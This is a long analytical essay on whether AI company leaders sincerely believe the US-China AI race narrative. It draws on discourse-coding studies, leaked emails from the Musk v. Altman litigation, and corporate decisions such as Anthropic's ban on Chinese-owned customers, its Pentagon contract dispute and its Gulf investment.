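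Pérez-Urbina labeled individual sentences, for instance as promising a utopia, calling technology the engine of progress or dismissing a worry. Each label is worth one or two points for or against the doctrine. A text's adherence score is its points for the doctrine minus its points against, per 1,000 words. For example, a 2,000-word article might have six sentences that call technology the engine of progress, worth two points each, and four that overrate efficiency, worth one each. That makes 16 points for the doctrine, or eight per 1,000 words. If the article also earned three points per 1,000 words against the doctrine, its score would be five.

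The typical text leaned moderately toward the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* scored near the top, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were among the texts most opposed to it. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of utopia with a claim that technology drives progress. In 13, the author acknowledged some risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote the remaining text, acknowledged no risks.

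The sample includes Altman's *Washington Post* article on democratic AI and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, two of the best-known statements of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing. But the coding scheme has no label for China, democracy or rivalry between countries, so its scores measure how much faith the two men put in technology but not how they use the threat of autocracy.

### One proposal under two schemes

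In the entente passage of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei urges allied democracies to build AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. How a study classifies this passage depends heavily on its coding scheme.

Under the Harvard rules, this passage is easy to classify as that of a national security hawk. The typical phrases for that category include "export controls", "adversary" and "strategic advantage", and the passage is about all three.

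Under Pérez-Urbina's scheme, by contrast, the passage could count against techno-supremacy, because it responds to a danger, autocrats with powerful AI, with two political remedies, an alliance and a chip ban. The scheme gives two points against techno-supremacy to any sentence that meets a concern with a remedy that isn't mainly technological. In a 2,000-word text, one such sentence would lower the adherence score by one. A coder who saw building quickly as the core of the plan might label the remedy technological instead, which would raise the score by one. Applying both labels would leave the score unchanged.

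So a plan for staying ahead of China counts as hawkish under one scheme and, on the most likely reading, as a sign of moderation under the other. Both results are reasonable because the schemes measure different things. But Pérez-Urbina cites the essay as an example of "benign techno-optimism", and a reader who knew only that description would not guess that the essay recommends military superiority over rivals.

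### Who raises the race, and in what terms

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, including the ones at which Altman and Amodei testified, to learn which beliefs about AI the witnesses and senators shared. She took passages of one to six lines from about 15 hours of testimony by 21 people and grouped them into three themes: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are advancing the country's values and interests by building it. She calls the last one "AI nationalism".

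Leach argues that senators often dropped the industry's caveats, and her best evidence concerns AI's benefits. Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification. If senators treated claims about China similarly, they could repeat an executive's guarded warning as fact, but Leach gives no example of that.

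Leach's own examples of nationalism don't support her claim that industry witnesses connected AI to American values and senators then took up the idea. Senator Coons, whom she quotes on Chinese values, spoke at the first hearing. Nvidia's chief scientist, whom she quotes on preserving America's lead, testified at the third, and the start-up executive who warned against copying China's rules testified at the fifth. Hawley had also raised China at the first hearing before any witness spoke. On this evidence, senators raised the theme on their own at least as much as they learned it from companies.

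Leach also stretches the category of nationalism. One of her examples is Altman's wish that a new law not "stop the innovation from happening with smaller companies, open source models" or small-scale research. He doesn't mention any country in that sentence, and under the Harvard scheme it would probably count as accelerationist or open AI innovator. Leach reads it as an appeal to the American dream in defense of unfettered development, but at the same hearing Altman asked for licenses for the most powerful models.

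Leach doesn't mention a second coder or say how many passages fell under each theme, so we can't tell how common nationalism was. She describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but she counts only ten of 16 as industry representatives, and 21 people testified in all. Her table also classes Marcus and Bengio as partly industry, and both criticized how the companies were proceeding.

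*When the chips are down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, examines more directly how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to get the policies it wants. Transformer's history of the idea, by one of the four, draws largely on that paper. Its examples go well beyond the frontier laboratories. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the safety bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Palantir's chief executive said that either America or its adversaries would "own AI", while his company was winning large defense contracts.

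The examples show that many companies used the argument when they stood to gain from it. They don't show how often the same companies asked for things without mentioning China, because the article, as a history of the narrative, collects cases where it appears. Google's submission and Altman's 2023 testimony, which hardly mention China, would not stand out in such a history. The article also acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

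*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the study in arguing that technology companies do much of the lobbying for a race, and likens them to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats. The cases support the claim about lobbying. Showing that the companies exaggerate the threat would also require evidence about China, which a study of American texts can't provide.

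In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) asked how racial ideas shape American talk of an AI arms race. In 2022 and 2023 she set up daily Google alerts for eight phrases, such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", skimmed the headlines and chose the relevant articles. She then interpreted their language without coding or counting it.

McInerney found that writers and officials often describe the contest as one between civilizations. One commentator traced China's supposed advantage to Confucius. An American general suggested that U.S. military AI would be more ethical because America is a "Judeo-Christian society". McInerney connects this language to older fears of Asian invasion and to a habit of treating Chinese people, including Chinese Americans, as agents of the Chinese state. She cites the China Initiative, a Justice Department program begun in 2018 to catch economic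 spies. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the people charged under the program were of Chinese heritage.

Of her evidence, the American panic over Japanese technology in the 1980s is the hardest to reconcile with the democracy framing. Japan was a democracy and an ally, yet Americans described its rise in much the same alarmed terms they now use for China's. Fear of autocracy can't explain that panic, so it may not fully explain the alarm about China.

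This doesn't settle any particular executive's motives. McInerney wants people to distinguish the Communist Party from the Chinese people, and Amodei usually does. He names the party, and he wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. McInerney accepts that criticism of the party's repression is legitimate, but she objects to the 2021 security commission's phrase "value competition", and Altman and Amodei argue something close to that. Her article doesn't make clear where a contrast between governments becomes one between civilizations, and the judgment on both men depends on where that line is.

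### Whether the talk has changed

The crudest measure of change is the number of web pages that use the phrase "AI arms race." McInerney quotes a 2018 article by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, which reported that Google had fewer than 300 results for the phrase before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time the article was written. That growth is too large to be a quirk of the search engine. But the count includes pages that criticize the phrase as well as pages that endorse it, and it ends years before most of the statements by today's AI leaders.

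Pérez-Urbina compares each author's earlier and later text. Five of the seven authors scored higher on techno-supremacy in the later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Altman moved from moderate to extreme within 2024. Pérez-Urbina suggests that technical breakthroughs, commercial rivalry and competition with China all contributed.

Where possible, the study picked two different kinds of text by each author, such as an op-ed and a blog post. This gives a fuller picture of each person, but makes it hard to tell whether a difference between the texts reflects a change of mind or a change of occasion. Altman's earlier piece was about who should control AI, and his later one was about the prosperity it could bring. Amodei's earlier text was a speech about a safety policy, and his later one was an essay about AI's benefits. Almost anyone would sound more hopeful on the later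 topics. Pérez-Urbina also warns that such differences may reflect audience and purpose rather than a shift in conviction.

Some of the supporting figures are also weaker evidence than they look. The paper notes that four of the five texts with the most quasi-religious faith in technology came after the launch of ChatGPT. But ten of the 14 texts came after the launch, so five picked at random would include between three and four later ones on average. The figure for competition with China and "bad actors" is three out of five, slightly below that average. Even five out of five, the result for belief in quick technical fixes, would happen by chance about one time in eight.

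Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) analyzed 1,041 AI policy documents published over a decade by nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. Talk of a race had led them to expect that rivalry between America and China would split these bodies into incompatible camps, but they found less division than that and summarized the pattern as "Different approaches, shared priorities". The study didn't cover companies, whose lobbying may overstate the rivalry. The documents it did cover may understate it, because international organizations tend to write what all their members can accept.

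### Why a label can't reveal a motive

Coders judge only the wording of a text, so they give a sincere warning and a cynical one the same label if the two are worded alike. More coders and better agreement between them would make the labels more reliable, but would not help show which warnings were sincere.

The Harvard study partly hides this problem. It instructed Gemini to "infer the submitter's underlying priorities or concerns" rather than rely on key phrases. The labels therefore include Gemini's guesses about what each writer wanted, and one of the writers was Google, which makes Gemini. Elsewhere, Carvão and colleagues write that large companies and venture capitalists have "distinct motivations" for wanting federal law to override state laws, with the companies wanting certainty at scale and the investors wanting low barriers for start-ups. The reasons each group gave are plausible,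 but a lobbyist would give a respectable reason in a submission to the government whatever the real one was.

Pérez-Urbina is more careful and says the scores don't measure anyone's beliefs. The paper recommends comparing what executives say with what their companies do, for example by checking whether a firm that praises responsible AI lobbies against rules.

The researchers' views also affect what they find. Leach starts from the position that the industry overstates what AI can do, and she reads talk of American values as a way to shut out criticism. Pérez-Urbina describes the paper as discourse against the doctrine it studies. Carvão is a former IBM executive who invests in start-ups, and his study portrays IBM as a champion of trust. All three are open about this, and they quote enough for readers to judge many of the labels. But someone who considered China a serious threat might classify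 Leach's examples of nationalism as "security concerns" and could defend that choice just as well.

Some of these critics also share sources, so their views are not wholly independent. McInerney gathered her articles as a fellow of the AI Now Institute, which had already identified the technology industry and the defense establishment as the most vocal advocates of an arms race. Leach also cites the institute's work. He and Heeks reviewed the wider literature in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* and found the same criticism, that the narrative serves technology firms and defense contractors. Such a review can show that many scholars make this criticism, but it doesn't add new evidence for it.

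Systematic coding could still help show whether a leader's message changes with the audience. That would take a different sample, made up of everything one leader said to investors, legislators and the public over the same few months, including texts that never mention China. Coders would not be told which audience each text was for. None of these studies compares texts this way.

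## What internal documents and insiders' accounts show

Private messages can sometimes show whether a warning is sincere, because people tend to explain their reasons more bluntly to colleagues than to voters. OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015 with a promise to spread AI technology as widely as possible. A month later one of them, Ilya Sutskever, told the others that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI came closer. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, answered "Yup." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes these messages and an answer that Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted for a *Wired* fact-checker in March 2016. Brockman admitted that giving research away might not be best in the long run, but he did not mention recruitment.

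However, the public sees only the private messages that someone has chosen to release. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission. That March OpenAI published some of his old emails to show that he had backed raising huge sums, Fortune (2024) reported. It released more in December, and court filings and the 2026 trial added others. In one email from the March release, Musk wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI had blacked out. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) gives the name in the trial exhibit as "Demis", meaning Hassabis.

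Private messages can also be hasty, and may reflect a passing mood more than a settled view. In March 2026, Amodei apologized for a leaked memo in which he had called OpenAI's staff "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*).

### The rival OpenAI's founders feared

In the founders' emails, the rival is nearly always Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. When Altman first suggested an AI laboratory to Musk, in May 2015, he argued that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". At least nine threads in the email archive name Google or DeepMind as a competitor, and only one discusses China as a threat.

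Besides losing business, OpenAI's founders feared that DeepMind's success could lead to a dictatorship. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman and Sutskever told Musk in September 2017 that they shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". They added that the control Musk was demanding over OpenAI could let him become a dictator too. As late as October 2020, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had no hope of matching DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft was the best source of that money. These were competitors' suspicions, and none of the exhibits The Verge describes shows Hassabis planning a dictatorship.

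The reasoning in the emails closely resembles the later argument about China. In both, whoever builds AGI first may gain unchecked power, the front-runner can't be trusted with it, and so OpenAI needs a great deal of money. The emails fit two explanations. OpenAI may have reused an argument for raising money, with China in place of Google. But someone who sincerely feared concentrated power would also have worried about Google in 2016, when it was the obvious leader, and about China once DeepSeek had come close to the best American models. The emails do count against the idea that fear of autocratic governments first made OpenAI's founders want to lead.

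On July 21, 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about Beijing's new AI plan. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed completely and set out three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and eventually a "Government project", with no date. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces the email with the lines after that blacked out. Musk then suggested talking at the weekend, so the emails don't record what they decided.

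Musk was not writing for the public, so the email is good evidence that he worried about Chinese theft in 2017, but it does little to show that the worry changed OpenAI's plans. Eight days earlier, Brockman had reported that he, Sutskever and Musk all thought the nonprofit structure might no longer be right. Musk himself called China "another" reason. Becoming a for-profit company also would not in itself have made the research harder to steal.

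OpenAI published this exchange in December 2024 with an introduction that told Musk to compete in the marketplace instead of the courtroom, then added, "It is critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI." The emails below it are mostly about money, control and computing power. OpenAI was using the AI race as an argument against a lawsuit about its own legal structure. That lawsuit affects American leadership only if slowing OpenAI would also slow American AI development.

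The small number of emails about China is weaker evidence than it looks. The lawsuit was about why OpenAI started to seek profits, so lawyers on both sides had much more reason to look for messages about fundraising and Google than about China.

In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan meaning that it was better to live under communism than to die in a nuclear war. He explained that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race to build AGI. But he gave this advice under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he was thinking about its reputation as well as its principles.

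The early emails also help explain what Altman means by democratic AI. In June 2015 he told Musk that he wanted to use the first general AI for "individual empowerment", because spreading it widely seemed safest. That is close to what he said in July 2026, so he didn't invent this meaning to oppose restrictions on open models. In the same email he proposed a board of five to decide how to use the technology when the right choice wasn't obvious. The five were himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A month earlier he had promised to support all regulation, but his proposal gave voters no part in these decisions.

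### Altman's claim to intelligence officials

Two years later, Altman invoked the Manhattan Project again, this time with China as the rival. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described in the *New Yorker* what he had told US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017. He reportedly said that Beijing had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", and asked for billions in government money so that OpenAI could keep up. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." According to the passage, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman made the claim at several meetings, and after one of them he told an official that he would follow up with evidence but never did.

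Intelligence agencies found no sign of such a program, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman told the *New Yorker* that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly that way, which is not a denial.

China did publish an ambitious AI plan that July, so Altman could have had honest reasons to raise the subject. But if he meant that plan, he could have named it when officials asked for evidence in any meeting after it came out. He also had a reason to ask for billions whatever China was doing. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company realized in early 2017 that it would need billions for computing power. On July 12, before the Chinese plan appeared, Sutskever wrote in an email that OpenAI should expand from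 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that it could probably build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He called funding the biggest thing outside the company's direct control, and the unredacted part of the email doesn't mention China.

The story is limited evidence because the official who spoke of a sales pitch is unnamed and the meetings took place almost nine years before the article. The official could also find out whether evidence of a Chinese program existed, but not whether Altman believed a rumor about one. Still, an executive who believed the rumor and wanted the government to act had good reason to send whatever evidence he had.

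Altman's choice of rival also seems to have depended on who was listening. He wrote about Google to Musk, who feared DeepMind, and reportedly spoke about China to officials whose job was to watch foreign governments. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman's Manhattan Project comparison cast China as the Nazis "in a national security context" and Google in a corporate one. Farrow said that Altman very often "wants what you want in this moment". If Farrow is right, Altman adapts both his private and his public remarks to his listeners, so the private ones are no better a guide to his beliefs.

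That judgment may be too harsh for 2023. Biden's national security officials told the reporters that Altman had privately urged them to regulate AI more heavily. This matched what he was telling senators in public, at least while the White House and the Senate subcommittee both welcomed the message.

### The "countries plan"

The *New Yorker* article includes another story from 2017 that is harder to reconcile with fear of autocracy. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, had presented ways to avoid a global arms race over AI. Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI could instead make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Hedley summed up Brockman's logic as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" according to Landymore in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*.

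Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the idea to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's safest choice leaves all of them worse off. Every government would pay OpenAI for fear of what might happen if only the others did. Executives discussed the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that OpenAI called this description "ridiculous" and said people had only "batted around" general ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. Brockman says he wasn't serious. As Marantz recalled, one defense was that OpenAI had discussed giving the technology to these countries, not selling it.

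Clark later co-founded Anthropic, so he has a commercial reason to make OpenAI look bad. But the *New Yorker* says it also reviewed documents from the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already said in 2024 that he had heard of such a plan "from multiple people", according to Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. His account is secondhand, so it shows only that the *New Yorker*'s sources didn't make the story up in 2026.

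If Brockman was serious, he can't have thought that an autocracy with AGI would be a disaster for free countries, unless he planned to take the money and never deliver. Yet in July of the same year he told Musk that he agreed "100%" about the danger of China obtaining OpenAI's work. Perhaps he hadn't thought hard about either statement. Altman's part is less clear. Hedley believed Altman was more concerned about losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers, but that is a colleague's interpretation of his motives. Altman also didn't become chief executive until 2019. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI had no firm commitment to a democratic lead in 2017 than that Altman was insincere when he wrote about one in 2024.

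### A warning about theft

In a July 2024 article in the *Washington Post*, Altman called for better security at AI companies. A few months earlier, OpenAI had fired an employee who said he had been asking for the same thing.

Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview that June. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or its most important technical secrets. Some of the company's leaders told him the memo was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to at least two board members, and HR gave him an official warning. He says HR told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. When OpenAI fired him months later, he says, the company told him the memo was a major reason. Transformer's *OpenAI employee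 says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI had also accused him of sharing a document with sensitive information, which he denies.

OpenAI did not answer Transformer's questions, but it later told the *New York Times* that his concerns had not led to his departure. OpenAI may have reprimanded him for going over his managers' heads. It may also have distrusted him because he was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return after the board fired Altman in November 2023.

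If his account is accurate, it counts seriously against OpenAI on the test of whether a company's requests follow from its claims. A company that feared Chinese theft should have welcomed the memo, even from an employee it found difficult. But only OpenAI's files could confirm what the personnel department said, and Aschenbrenner soon built a career on warning about the same danger.

### Amodei on money from the Gulf

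In July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff, in a Slack message obtained by *WIRED*, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Two months earlier, Altman and Musk had joined President Trump at a meeting with Saudi Arabia's crown prince, which Anthropic's leaders did not attend. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the message with Amodei's public argument that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

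Amodei acknowledged the conflict, writing that the investment would enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

His main reason was the amount of money. *WIRED*'s *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* reports that he estimated the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that access to it would be a very large benefit if Anthropic wanted "to stay on the frontier". He distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it control of AI hardware. He opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, as he opposed chip sales to China, because autocrats could use the hardware to gain military power, which a purely financial investment would not give them. He admitted that the hope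 of future investment might give these governments some influence over Anthropic, and said the company should refuse if they asked for more influence.

Anthropic replied that it believed in sharing AI's benefits and served the Middle East commercially under its usage policy. This reply was more about its customers than its investors.

Amodei's distinction is consistent with his public writing in January 2025, when he wanted China to share in AI's benefits without gaining military dominance. His Slack message applied much the same rule to the Gulf. He also told employees that the plan had a real moral downside, which he had little reason to do if he talked about democracy only to impress officials and customers. But many employees had joined because of Anthropic's mission, so he needed to justify the decision in terms of that mission, and he could expect a message to the whole staff to leak.

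The argument about staying on the frontier is the weakest part of Amodei's case because it has no obvious limit. If the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders, almost any source of money becomes acceptable when the alternative is falling behind. His entente strategy offered countries AI's benefits in return for supporting the democracies. As investors, autocratic governments would share in the profits without promising such support.

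### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

The most serious insider's account of Meta and China mostly concerns the years before Meta built large language models. Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on global policy at Facebook until 2017, testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She said executives had secretly worked with the Chinese government to win business there worth $18 billion. She said they developed censorship tools for Beijing and, starting in 2015, briefed Communist Party officials on AI and other technologies. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", and said it does not operate its services in China today.

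Meta's second point doesn't rebut her account, since she was describing a failed attempt to enter China. She had inside knowledge of those years, but she had also just published a memoir that Meta was trying to stop her from promoting. She also linked Meta's Llama models to DeepSeek's success, which she could not have witnessed because she left long before Meta released Llama.

If she is right about the briefings, Facebook was teaching Chinese officials about AI three years before Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. That would suggest the company's view of China changed with its business prospects there. Facebook might also have learned from its failure there how hard the Chinese government was to deal with, but its executives would still have helped the country they later warned about.

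There is much less to compare for Google DeepMind and xAI. The emails released from the Musk lawsuit, and the exhibits made public by May 1, 2026, include no private discussion of China by Hassabis. They do include a January 2016 email to Musk in which he argued that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". Google had a commercial reason to dislike OpenAI's openness, but he made the argument privately to a competitor, who was unlikely to be swayed by a sales pitch. Most of the other exhibits about him record what his rivals feared or had heard.

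Musk's email about China predates xAI by almost six years. The closest comparable record from xAI is an exchange of texts in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Washington. Musk asked Zuckerberg whether he would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. Zuckerberg asked to discuss it live, and Musk said he would call in the morning. There is no record of any reasons they gave each other, about China or anything else.

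## Whether the companies act on the claim when it costs them

It is fairer to compare the five leaders by their companies' conduct than by internal records, because very few private messages about China have come out of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Each company has had to decide whom to sell to, whose money to take and which laws to fight. In some of those decisions, acting on what its leader had said about China or democracy would have meant giving up profit.

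A costly decision can be evidence that an executive is sincere, but not proof. Suppose he is equally likely to be a believer or an opportunist. If 60% of believers would turn away a certain customer, but only 20% of opportunists would, a refusal raises the chance that he is a believer from 50% to 75%. The remaining 25% is the chance that he is an opportunist who refused for another reason, such as good publicity. A profitable decision is much weaker evidence. If 95% of believers and 99% of opportunists would sign a certain contract, signing it lowers the chance that he is a believer only from 50% to 49%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a decision reveals little about motive whenever it is profitable enough that nearly all believers and opportunists would make it.

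### Anthropic turns away Chinese-owned customers

If autocracies would use powerful AI as Amodei fears, Anthropic shouldn't sell it to companies that Beijing can command. It already refused customers inside China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned by firms based in China or another barred country, wherever that company operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that the law in such countries can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. The Decoder reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that might lose access.

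In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei later put the lost revenue at "several hundred million dollars." He didn't say what period this covered, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $5 billion when it announced the ban. If the loss was $400 million a year, Anthropic gave up around 8% of its revenue, which is a real sacrifice for a company that was still losing money.

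OpenAI blocked developers in China from its models in July 2024, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) was wrong to describe Anthropic's ban as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's ban was new in that it applied a test of ownership, which extended it to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

The ban also served Anthropic's interests. In its announcement, Anthropic warned that these customers could distill its models and compete with American companies. Any business might stop supplying a competitor that was copying its product, so cutting off Alibaba, which builds its own models, is weak evidence of Amodei's beliefs. But the rule also covers Chinese-owned carmakers, banks and game studios, which mostly pose no such threat. Refusing their business is harder to explain commercially, so it is better evidence of sincerity.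 Anthropic may have hoped to win goodwill in Washington, but the administration had just agreed to let Nvidia sell chips to China, so it was not clear that it would welcome the ban.

### Whether chip controls shield Anthropic from cheap rivals

Anthropic has lost much less by supporting chip controls, since it doesn't sell chips. The main risk was to its relationship with Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Saying that about an investor and supplier took some conviction, although Nvidia had its own reasons to keep a large customer.

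The controls could protect Anthropic from Chinese competition, because a Chinese lab with fewer chips can train only smaller or less refined models and can serve fewer customers at once. Anthropic emphasized the limit on serving customers when it objected to H20 sales in July 2025.

But Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, which weakens this protection. An American business can run Kimi K3 on chips rented from an American cloud company, and export controls don't prevent this. If a job costs $10 with Claude and $2 with a Chinese model run this way, export controls don't change the price gap. They help Anthropic only if they delay the next Chinese model long enough that customers will pay $10 for something clearly better.

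Chip controls therefore protect Anthropic's technical lead more than its prices. A ban on Chinese open models in the United States would protect its prices directly, but Amodei opposed banning open models when Washington was considering it in July 2026. He instead wanted safety tests and a crackdown on distillation. These could hinder some Chinese competitors, but a company that mainly wanted protection from cheap rivals could have asked for much more.

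### The dispute with the Pentagon

Amodei's argument also implies that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves, and Anthropic has supplied it. He wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. This work fits Amodei's beliefs, but it also brought in money and prestige, so it hardly tests them.

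Anthropic was tested over two limits in its contracts, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

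Amodei knew much of what he was risking. The Pentagon had threatened to apply that label, which Amodei said the government had never before used against an American company. It had also threatened to force Anthropic to remove the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. He pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

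Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company is suing the government, so it has a strong incentive to make the damage sound large. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei had told customers in March that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. Each statement suited its audience, but both may be accurate, since a few very large customers could account for most of the loss.

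The courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one of two designations was "unlawful retaliation" against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

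Anthropic also gained something from refusing. Many of its employees had joined because of its principles, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. But Amodei could not have known the publicity would be so good, and he had been warned about the punishment. An executive who talked about democracy only to win government business would almost certainly have signed.

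The refusal is evidence that Amodei believes a democracy must not use AI to become more like its enemies. It doesn't show that he fears a Chinese lead. The two beliefs conflicted here, because if American superiority in AI will decide whether free countries survive, the Pentagon's loss of Claude hurt the side he wants to win. He tried to limit the damage by offering to keep Claude available until the Pentagon had another supplier.

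His two objections also had different grounds, one democratic and one technical. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that current AI wasn't reliable enough for them, and he offered to help improve its reliability.

Critics can reasonably ask why a private company should limit what an elected government does within the law. Amodei replied that the law had not caught up with AI, since officials can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. This concession is important because declining to sell a product leaves the final decision with the government.

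A day after Anthropic refused, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for classified systems. He said that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but the contract also allowed "all lawful purposes". He later admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The agreement is weak evidence of whether he believes that democracies should lead, because he would have had reason to sign it whether he wanted the American military to have good AI or just wanted the contract.

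### Gulf investors and a data center in Abu Dhabi

Anthropic did not make a similar sacrifice with investors. Amodei told his staff in July 2025 that the company would seek Gulf money, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund then joined three funding rounds in a row. Those rounds raised $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and then $65 billion from all investors combined, according to Zawya. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, co-led the February round and also holds stakes in OpenAI and xAI, according to Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX co-leads $30 billion funding round in AI startup Anthropic*.

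Amodei justified taking this money by saying that Anthropic needed it to stay among the leading companies. That was plausible in 2025, but less so by the last of these rounds, which large American investment firms led and which valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The company could probably have raised the money without Qatar, perhaps on slightly worse terms. The argument weakened further in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed training its next model and so showed that it could accept moving more slowly.

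OpenAI went further in the Gulf by agreeing to put computing hardware there. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a program for governments that wanted to build on what it called "democratic AI rails". The first partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of hereditary monarchies that allows no political parties. OpenAI and G42, an Emirati technology company, planned a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE's national security adviser chairs both G42 and MGX.

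Other non-democracies have signed up for milder arrangements. When OpenAI announced an education program for governments in January 2026, the first members included Jordan, Kazakhstan and the UAE, alongside democracies such as Estonia and Greece. Helping teachers in Kazakhstan use ChatGPT gives its government little new power. Hosting a gigawatt of advanced chips could give a government much more, because it might one day seize the site or demand access.

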